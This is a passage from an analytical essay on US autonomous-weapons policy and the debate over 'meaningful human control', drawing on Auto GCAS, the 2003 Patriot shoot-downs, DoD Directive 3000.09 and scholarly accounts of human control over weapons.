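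Approval time is also hard to interpret without knowing what the person had to check. In seven seconds an operator may be able to compare an aircraft's tail with a picture, but not work out who else is in a house. An operator who approves a strike on a house that quickly must be relying on somebody else's assessment of the harm to civilians. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether anyone made one, and how recently.

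American commanders face a similar problem. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets, to give senior commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days to reach them. Kahn and colleagues describe such software as a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. The United States argues that faster information could leave more time for each decision, but it could equally lead an army to make many more decisions without spending more time on any of them.

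### Software that takes over the aircraft

The United States' example of automation that serves human intentions is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in September 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, become disoriented or focus too much on a target. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an Air Force Research Laboratory article.

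*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) explained that most earlier systems only sounded a warning and left the pilot to act. A warning does not help an unconscious pilot. Auto GCAS runs in the background and uses the aircraft's position and performance, together with a digital terrain map, to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If it is, the software waits until the last instant, rolls the wings level, and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it. Air Combat Command reported that, under one of the Air Force's design rules, the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

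On a training flight with an Arizona squadron, a student pilot lost consciousness and his F-16 headed for the ground. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the pilot woke in time to join in the recovery. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first pilot the system saved was making a steep strafing attack, and it pulled the aircraft out a split second before impact. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both counts are undated and come from organisations that developed the system, but it is hard to see how an unconscious pilot in a dive would have survived without it. The US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's 2026 report *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

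The strafing case is good evidence for the American argument. The pilot was steering towards the ground but did not intend to hit it. The software took control from him for a few seconds and carried out his intention better than he was doing. It would be wrong, in this case, for a rule to treat the loss of human control as a loss of human authority.

Terrain is an unusually easy case, though, because it stays where the map shows it and nobody disguises it. An enemy moves, hides and tries to deceive sensors, and civilians walk into places that were empty when the commander planned the attack. The engineers also knew in advance that almost every pilot would want to avoid crashing. There is no comparable general preference they could build into a machine for deciding whether destroying a particular vehicle is worth the risk to the family in the next house.

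Errors also have different consequences. If Auto GCAS pulls up unnecessarily, the pilot may lose a chance to attack, but can usually fly round and try again. A missile strike on the wrong target cannot be undone. In targeting, the closest counterpart to Auto GCAS is probably software that stops an attack, such as the device in Smith's example that might prevent a soldier from firing at a hospital. Auto GCAS's record therefore supports automated vetoes better than automated attacks. However, even a veto could lead to deaths if it disarmed soldiers under fire.

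### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Automation went much worse with Patriot, an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people according to Horowitz and Kahn. The fullest account of the human side comes from John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who had worked with the system since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

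A Patriot crew can run the system in semi-automatic mode, where it will not fire until an operator authorises it, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. Raytheon, the manufacturer, has described this as automated operation with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few other objects fly there, and in a nuclear war the military would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many aircraft are not targets. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because its software handled ambiguous situations badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not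 to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in the system and kept relying on automatic mode. It also reduced its crews' training and level of experience. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 incidents later told him he had predicted everything that happened.

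In the first incident, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the unit fired on it in self-defence, as its rules allowed. Commanders then wanted another check before any further launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No missile could launch until somebody made a launcher ready.

The F-18 was lost under this arrangement:

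1. Electromagnetic interference caused the radar to report a ballistic missile where there was none.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare.
3. The units under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. He either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.
4. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired.
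5. Near its expected target the missile switched to its own seeker, which found no ballistic missile but did find the F-18, and destroyed it.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley called this hindsight bias. He doubted the crew knew they had fired on an aircraft, since their screens had shown the target as a missile.

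In its 2018 paper, the United States argued that studies of the Patriot accidents show such failures "can often result from operator error", and that better training and closer adherence to established procedures could prevent them. The paper's list of safeguards also included engineering, testing and clear interfaces, so American officials did not place all the blame on the crews.

Hawley agrees that training was poor. He criticises the Army for drilling crews in rote procedures instead of teaching them to question the system, and writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". But by his account the crews followed their training, and following procedure more closely would not have helped, because the procedure was to trust the machine. He also thinks the design made their job too hard. In automatic mode, an operator had few chances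 to influence an engagement. The crew's main job was to watch for rare errors, which people do badly. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of the accidents, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley eventually doubted whether anyone could say what training would be adequate for such a job, and called it in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

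Events after 2003 do not quite settle the disagreement. The Army added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to query the system's identifications, yet similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. That supports Hawley's view of the design. But the Army did not lengthen training much, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became experts, so it never really tried the remedy the United States recommends.

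The Army's choices seem to have mattered as much as the hardware. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their doctrine and training can create automation bias. If an operator trusts a machine because the Army taught him to, the error is not purely his own. Returning to manual control would not solve the problem either. Hawley accepts that people need the automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and that a crew that supervised it too closely could be overwhelmed.

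Experience with Patriot also weakens the American claim that automation leaves operators free to think. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues more generally that systems that reduce mental effort can also encourage people to let the system judge for them. Patriot crews had less to do from moment to moment, but they had more indicators to watch and less practice at running an air battle themselves. Spare time helps operators only if they know enough to use it and can still change what the system does.

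### What does "meaningful" exclude?

Supporters of human control can reply that they never asked for the kind of control the button-presser has in the American example. Article 36 had added "meaningful" five years before the US paper because "human control" alone would exclude almost nothing. Meaningful human control requires enough information, time and ability to act for a person to make a real decision, which pressing a button by reflex is not. The United States nevertheless applied the word to the situation it was added to exclude, writing that its operator might have "meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system".

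The reply answers the example, but the American objection still applies to any text that mentions only "human control". Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. According to Hawley, officials and developers were confident that the requirement was met even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. The word "judgment" can be abused in the same way. Hawley considers the old requirement similar to current Pentagon policy, which requires weapons to be designed to "allow" people to exercise appropriate judgment. An operator may still exercise none, which a speaker quoted by Breaking Defense (2017) called "the illusion of human judgment". To exclude an operator who just presses the button, the Pentagon has to rely on its other rules, such as those on training and interfaces.

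Part of the distinction between control and judgment still holds despite this reply. An operator with good information, plenty of time and a working button to refuse a strike would have every condition for meaningful control, but could still approve every strike out of habit, without exercising judgment. Under either standard, an inspector could not detect this directly, because no one can observe what an operator is thinking. An army could look for indirect signs, such as whether operators ever reject a recommendation, or whether they notice false targets that trainers plant in exercises.

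The F-18 case shows the reverse problem. It counts as a case of little judgment because nobody had judged that it was right to fire. But the tactical director had decided to get ready and wait, and the system fired anyway because he did not understand what his order would do. Thinking more carefully about the target would not have saved the aircraft unless he had also known which mode his launchers were in. The United States can accurately describe this as a failure to carry out human intentions, and its critics can accurately describe it as a loss of control. The director needed a system that would not turn an order to prepare into an order to fire, which is a different remedy from giving a button-presser the time and the habit of questioning what the machine recommends.

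## What does US policy require instead of human control?

Directive 3000.09 has rules to prevent operators from approving targets by reflex and machines from firing when nobody meant them to. But it does not require a person to approve each attack, and it sets no minimum amount of human judgment. It specifies what the US armed forces must build into a weapon, how they must test it and whose approval they need. It mostly leaves designers and commanders to decide how much people should do in an attack.

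### What the armed forces must build and test

The directive's main requirement is that weapons be designed to "allow" their users to exercise appropriate judgment. This requirement does not itself oblige users to exercise that judgment.

Other parts of the US Department of Defense directive apply to the weapon's users, who must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may shoot. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". So if a weapon uses AI, its users must exercise judgment, and its designers must make that possible. The users' duty is very general, however, and the directive gives no method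 for checking whether they have met it.

The rules on testing are more specific. The services must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and must look for unanticipated behaviour. They must also test later changes to the software. The directive lists human error as only one possible cause of failure, along with poor interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys, coding errors and cyberattacks.

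A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further human input. The ICRC counts limits on time and movement among the elements of human control, so a supporter of control would find this rule familiar. But the directive sets no maximum for either the time or the area, so a commander could intend a weapon to search one valley for ten minutes or a whole province for a week.

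The rules on interfaces most closely address the Patriot crew's problem in 2003, when an order to prepare the launcher caused it to fire. A weapon's interface must show trained operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform itself. If the launcher had clearly displayed "automatic: will fire when ready", the crew might have avoided shooting down the F-18.

Another of the Pentagon's AI principles, "governable", requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows "unintended behavior", an ability most people would call control.

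The effect of the AI rules depends on work that the Pentagon has not finished. The directive requires AI in weapons to comply with a department-wide plan for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Not all of this work concerns weapons, but the requirement to follow the plan is weaker while the plan is incomplete.

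### Which weapons need senior approval?

Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

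Before development, the officials examine the design and test plans. They check that the weapon will stay within its limits, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. They also check that people will be able to exercise judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes". Judgment during planning therefore counts, even if nobody makes a judgment at the moment of firing. Before fielding, the officials need evidence from tests that the interface, training and doctrine work, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change in its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

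Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if the military does not intend them to work autonomously in any mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
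- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

Weapons exempt from senior review must still meet the rules on design, testing and legal review. No exemption covers a lethal autonomous weapon that targets people. But the exemption for defending bases presumably covers systems like Patriot, which has killed friendly pilots.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on both what a weapon can do and what the military intends it to do. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely to detect only the target they chose. Saxon (2016), in *A human touch*, a legal study of the directive, thought the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons was becoming "a distinction without a difference". His example was a US anti-ship missile that the United States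 calls semi-autonomous, although it can fly hundreds of miles after release, then identify and destroy a target without human oversight. Under the directive, commanders still need approval to use an exempt weapon in a way that would have required review.

The directive does not assign one office to decide which weapons are exempt. Acquisition guidance must require officials to document each exemption, and the armed services must submit the weapons that need review. A working group can advise them, but only if they ask. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who conduct them. In its 2023 review of the directive, Human Rights Watch counted this waiver among the "significant loopholes". The waiver weakens oversight more than the standard itself, because the duties to design for judgment,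 test the weapon and have lawyers review it still apply. But a weapon could reach troops without senior officials checking whether anyone had met those duties.

No review decision on any weapon is public, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are or what level of human judgment Pentagon officials have accepted as appropriate. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. In January 2023 another official declined to tell campaigners whether that had changed. If there had been no reviews, Breaking Defense wrote, the reason could be that no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or that the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did.

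### What the directive does not require

The directive does not forbid any type of autonomous weapon, including weapons that target people. It only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny. An article in Lawfare described a widespread belief, even inside the Pentagon, that the directive bans some autonomous weapons. A former official recalled in War on the Rocks that many colleagues thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while some campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was "stockpiling killer robots in the basement".

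US policy also does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must act before the weapon can fire. By definition, an autonomous weapon can attack without that person acting, and the directive describes how to get such a weapon approved. Pentagon officials sometimes suggest otherwise. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, one official said that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both claims may be true of current practice, especially the second, since older automatic guns need no AI, but the directive would let the Pentagon change that practice.

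The directive is internal Defense Department policy, so it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, or the police. The Pentagon can also rewrite it without approval from Congress or other governments, whereas a party to a treaty cannot change the text alone.

### How much judgment is "appropriate"?

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not explain what an appropriate level of judgment is or who will determine it. The directive does lack a test of what is appropriate, so two officials could disagree about a weapon and find nothing in the text to settle the disagreement. Human Rights Watch is only partly right about who decides, because the directive names the officials who do so for weapons that need senior review. For exempt weapons, the ordinary process for buying weapons determines who decides.

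The Pentagon leaves the term open because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. A ship's crew cannot consider each missile in a salvo, while a commander attacking a house may have hours to decide. A minimum low enough for the ship's crew would require very little of the commander. This is a good argument against a single minimum for every weapon, but not against different minimums for different uses. The directive's exemptions already distinguish attacks on equipment from attacks on people, and defence from other uses, so officials evidently can write rules for classes of weapon.

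The United States came closer to defining good judgment in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the Geneva talks. The paper considers when a person may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a lawful target. That depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether the person weighs its assessment properly against other information, and how urgent the decision is. Relying on the assessment would seem reasonable if the machine rarely makes that mistake, intelligence reports support the assessment and fighting is under way. If the machine often makes that mistake, the surroundings contradict the assessment and there is no hurry, the person should look for more information before attacking.

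An operator who approved every target by reflex would fail this test because he would not weigh anything. The paper gives no figures, such as a maximum rate of false alarms, and the directive does not include the test. Still, the paper shows that American officials can say much about what judgment requires without setting one level of judgment for every weapon.

Saxon expected the standard's flexibility to undermine it. He argued that autonomous technology would keep getting faster, that armies would feel pressure to exploit its speed for military advantage, and that the directive's phrase would eventually become "ineffective and irrelevant". This could happen without anyone breaking the rules. If an enemy's weapons react in seconds, a check that takes a minute starts to look inappropriate, and the directive sets no minimum that would stop officials from dropping it.

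Some evidence now supports this prediction. According to the Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 and wrote that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it. But speed mainly threatens judgment at the moment of firing. A commander can still take hours to decide where and when to switch on a weapon that reacts in a second, so the standard would still have some meaning. The risk is that this early decision becomes the only one, and the commander makes it when the least is known about what the weapon will meet.

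### Carrying out what people intend

Instead of human control, the United States calls for weapons that "effectuate" the intentions of commanders and operators, which means doing what these people meant them to do and nothing else. Under the directive, the Pentagon tries to prevent unintended engagements, defined as the use of force against people or things that the weapon's users did not mean to target. The definition includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Pentagon aims to reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, but does not promise to eliminate them.

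The 2012 definition referred to force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets, and the 2023 one to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the change would exclude harm to things the weapon was not aiming at, such as civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The fear seems exaggerated, because the new definition has a clause on collateral damage that still covers serious harm of this kind. Human Rights Watch left out that clause when it quoted the definition.

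That clause also adds a legal limit to a definition that is otherwise about intention. Taken literally, it counts civilian harm that breaks the rule on proportionality as "unintended" even if the commander expected the harm and attacked anyway. The drafters may not have meant this, but it makes the standard somewhat stricter than requiring only that the weapon obey the commander.

A commander's intentions can also change while a weapon is in flight, as in the American example of the ceasefire. If the weapon strikes anyway, it carries out his original intention but violates his current one, and the directive does not specify which counts. Its time limit helps if the attack was due to end before the ceasefire began. But if the ceasefire comes ten minutes into a two-hour search, the weapon is still within its limit, and someone must be able to call it off to prevent the strike. The directive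 requires a way to intervene in weapons it classes as operator-supervised, but not in every autonomous weapon. To carry out people's intentions reliably over a long attack, a weapon therefore needs some of what supporters of the term "human control" mean by control.

How precisely people form their intentions also matters. Anyone can check afterwards whether a gunner's missile hit the particular tank he intended to hit. But if a commander intends to hit any tank in an area, hitting almost any tank there fulfils his intention. Suppose he sends a weapon to search a valley for six hours, and it destroys a tank whose crew fled that morning, while villagers are stripping it for scrap. The strike fulfils his intention if he meant to destroy any tank in the valley, but not if he meant to destroy tanks that still posed a threat. A vague intention is therefore easier to effectuate than a precise one,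 because fewer results count as failures.

A very specific description can be just as misleading. In the Kunar attack of May 2011 that Lewis described, the American soldiers intended to hit the people they could see on the ridge, and they did. They also intended to hit fighters, but the people were civilians. Whether this was an unintended engagement depends on whether the intended target is described as the people on the ridge or as fighters, and the directive gives no rule for choosing.

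### Targets the commander did not know about

The 2019 paper accepts that people may use a weapon to attack targets they "did not know of" when they switched it on. Its examples include a system that shoots down projectiles fired at a vehicle, and a field of anti-tank mines that a commander lays in a mountain pass because enemy tanks may come that way. The United States says the commander does not have to intend in advance to destroy any particular tank.

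He does have to meet several conditions under existing law. He must intend to attack only things that would be military objectives, such as incoming rockets, and the weapon must be reliable enough at attacking only those. When he activates it, he must judge that the risk to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage he expects. He must also take any other feasible precautions, which might include warning civilians, monitoring the weapon or having it deactivate itself. The paper adds that a machine that attacks enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire, so using it might itself be a precaution.

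These conditions partly answer the objection to vague intentions. A commander who sent a weapon to destroy any tank in a valley full of farms would still have to assess the danger to the farmers. The paper also warns that a weapon designed to hit a target its operator has chosen might cause "unanticipated problems" if people used it to find targets by itself. The United States thus recognises that the risks change when a weapon is sent to attack any tank instead of a particular one, though it sees no need for a new rule.

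The comparison with mines only partly supports the American case. It shows that people can lawfully use a weapon without knowing what it will hit. But governments also negotiated a protocol to the Convention that adds specific restrictions on mines to the general rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want something similar. The Pentagon's directive is not a substitute, because it excludes mines.

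A standard based on the commander's intention works well against malfunctions and sabotage. A weapon that misidentifies a bus as a tank, or that a hacker takes over, does something its commander did not intend, and the rules on testing and security address both risks. The standard works less reliably when facts change after launch, and it does not work at all when the intention is the problem. If a commander orders a missile strike on a school and the missile destroys it, the weapon has done what he intended.

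The United States answers that existing law already forbids such an attack, and that the directive requires everyone who uses these weapons to follow the law. Its 2019 paper called that law "a comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons. It is sensible to leave this to the law, because no engineer can design a missile that makes its commander's purpose lawful. Human control can't ensure a lawful purpose either, since a soldier with complete control of his rifle can still murder a civilian. The American answer is less convincing for attacks on unknown targets. Existing law requires the commander to assess the risk, but it sets no numerical limit on how large an area he may assess at once or how long the assessment remains valid. Supporters of new rules want governments to set those limits in advance, while the United States would leave them to commanders and their lawyers.

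### Changes in 2023 and 2026

The 2023 reissue did not alter the main standard. The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged and attributed the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible office and had earlier studied meaningful human control with Paul Scharre, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon wanted to clarify the language (*DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, 2023). *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) notes that Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 version.

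The reissue added requirements that weapons stay within an intended area as well as an intended time, and that their AI follow the department's ethical principles. The Pentagon also created the working group and set out when a modified weapon needs a new review, but it weakened the wording elsewhere. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2012 text required procedures to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, whereas the new text requires "sufficient confidence" that they are.

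The drafters also removed several uses of the word "control". One was in the old directive's warning about failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official told campaigners that the word raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to focus on judgment. That is a strange reason for this deletion, because the phrase was about hackers taking over a system and had nothing to do with operators' judgment. The new text still protects against outsiders "interfering with the operation of the system", so the change probably makes little practical difference. It may simply have brought the directive into line with what American diplomats were saying in Geneva.

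Human Rights Watch would have kept the word "control" because it covers both "the mental judgment and the physical act" needed to prevent harm. The physical act matters because, for example, the operator of a hijacked drone may correctly judge that it should not fire but be unable to stop it.

A larger revision may now be under way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The Pentagon could have revised the policy without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

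The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but it also calls for rigorous testing. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risk that a hurried update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. A House committee approved a bill telling the Pentagon to update the directive, and a Senate committee backed more detailed rules of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wanted the definitions updated, because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Any change would also affect AI companies whose contracts refer to Pentagon policy.

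The new version of the directive may have to address the word "control" again, because the memorandum requires it to be consistent with a policy that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is a short, usable definition of a concept that American diplomats have called too unclear to build a rule on. It covers control of the system, but doesn't address whether anyone has judged that an attack is right.

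## What do supporters of human control mean by it?

Most supporters of human control mean that people must understand a weapon well enough to predict what it will do, and must limit where, when and against what it uses force. A minority want a person to consider every target before the weapon fires, or to supervise the weapon in real time. The American objection is strong against this minority but much weaker against the rest, because they ask for something close to what the United States itself wants.

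### Article 36's four elements

Article 36's paper for the April 2016 talks in Geneva starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. Article 36, which coined the term "meaningful human control", had therefore explicitly ruled out this kind of button-pressing two years before the United States described it.

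The paper treats "meaningful" as a placeholder. "Appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open, which is what the control has to consist of. Article 36 proposed four elements:

- technology that is predictable and reliable, and transparent enough for its users to understand how it works;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the place of use;
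- timely human judgment and action, with the potential to intervene in time;
- accountability, both for the commander and for the people who produce and maintain the technology.

Judgment is therefore one part of control in this account. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) calls control "the mechanism by which human judgement is transmitted into the functioning of a technology". It adds that the necessary control is not "absolute control", since soldiers already use weapons without knowing exactly what will happen. The 2016 paper describes control as a way to achieve the commander's "intent", which is nearly the same as the American aim of effectuating intentions.

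Article 36 goes further than the United States on area and time. It reasons that, in equally complex places, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, so people have less control over it. For example, civilians may arrive or the commander may change his mind while the weapon is operating. But a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land, so no single limit in square kilometres would make sense everywhere.

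The law requires people to assess each "attack" but doesn't fix how big an attack can be. If a commander sends a weapon against a group of armoured vehicles in an area he knows well, one assessment can reasonably cover them all. But the more widely the vehicles are spread, the less he knows about what surrounds each one, and at some point his assessment is worth very little. Article 36 admits that neither the law nor its own four elements identify that point. It worries that armies will treat ever larger operations as single attacks, so that one broad assessment covers many strikes that nobody has considered separately.

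This is probably the best argument for a new rule, because it holds even if machines are accurate. It is also as much about judgment as control. A commander can assess a whole province less well than a single field, even if the weapon then does exactly what the commander intended.

### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gave a more demanding account in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He ranked weapons by what the person does before an attack.

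| Level | What the person and the software do | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
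| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

The verdicts rest on a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think automatically, they settle ambiguous cases at once, accept suggestions readily and ignore missing evidence. In one of Sharkey's examples, a man firing a rifle looks hostile, although a quick look around might show that he is shooting a wolf hunting his goats. Stress and time pressure make deliberation harder. Sharkey also cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with software for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the software's recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate.

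Sharkey calls these levels of control, but they measure the opportunity for judgment. At level 3 a person can stop every attack, yet Sharkey rejects that level because he expects people to approve whatever the software suggests. The American complaint that someone can have control without judgment doesn't apply to him, since he makes the same complaint.

The complaint that one standard cannot suit every weapon does apply to the guidelines. They make no exception for missile defence, so read literally they would rule out a Phalanx gun that fires by itself while its crew watches. Sharkey also keeps his committee's requirements of full awareness of the target area and a way to stop an attack quickly. Many ordinary weapons do not meet those requirements.

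The line between levels 2 and 3 is doubtful too. Someone with ten minutes to consider one proposed target may deliberate better than someone with one minute to choose from a list of 50. The West Point experiment also suggests that people do not always approve proposals automatically, although the cadets gave their own answers first. Time, training and information probably matter more than whether the software offers one target or several.

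### Control without direct supervision

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked what kind of control makes people morally responsible for what a machine does. The two philosophers, at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with a severe phobia of going outside may be unable to help a stranger in the street despite seeing an excellent reason to do so. The process that keeps them inside comes from their own mind but does not respond to reasons.

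The first condition for a weapon, which the philosophers call tracking, is that it must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. They define this with an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked what would happen if the facts were different. Let *P* be the statement that children are present at the target. A system tracks *P* if both of these hold:

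1. If *P* were true, the system would indicate that children are present.
2. If *P* were false, the system would not indicate it.

The system's behaviour must also change if the people's reasons change. A good test score does not prove that a system meets these conditions. The philosophers describe image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was relying on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

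Tracking a commander's reasons requires more than carrying out a loosely stated intention. A weapon that destroys the abandoned tank in the earlier example, which villagers are stripping for scrap, has carried out an order to hit any tank in the valley. But the commander presumably gave that order because tanks threatened his troops. The weapon responded to the tank's shape, not to a threat, so in this case it did not track his reason.

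The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what may result, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. The philosophers compare this to the case of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier. The same person must meet both parts, so nobody meets the condition if programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use somebody else's responsibility, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

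Neither condition requires anyone to be close to the weapon in space or time. The philosophers therefore disagree with scholars such as Peter Asaro, who think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They also disagree with Mark Roorda, who argued that NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough. They think commanders may be unable in practice to make all the assessments those procedures rely on. They thought robots of 2018 that started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings would fail the tracking condition, but later systems might meet it in the right kinds of operation. They also accept that people can have meaningful control over a weapon and still use it to commit a crime.

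The American objection to controlling the weapon directly doesn't apply to this account, and the tracing condition rules out control without understanding. The two conditions explain well what control is for, but a lawyer would struggle to apply them, and somebody drafting a treaty would find little wording to use. The relevant reasons might be those of a commander, a programmer or a legislature, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the required responsiveness varies with the context. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to make their framework easier to use, and began by resolving an ambiguity in current accounts.

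### Where can people apply control?

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, gives more practical guidance by describing three places where armed forces can apply control.

The first is the weapon's parameters. People decide what types of target it may attack, where and for how long, and engineers can make it shut down or destroy itself if it goes beyond those limits. When SIPRI wrote, autonomous weapons typically attacked only predefined objects, in situations where people would react too slowly, such as defence against incoming missiles.

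Armed forces can also control the environment in which they use the weapon, for example by fencing off a minefield or warning civilian ships and aircraft to stay away from an air-defence system. But fences and warning signs did not protect civilians well enough from anti-personnel mines, which the parties to the 1997 Ottawa Treaty agreed to ban.

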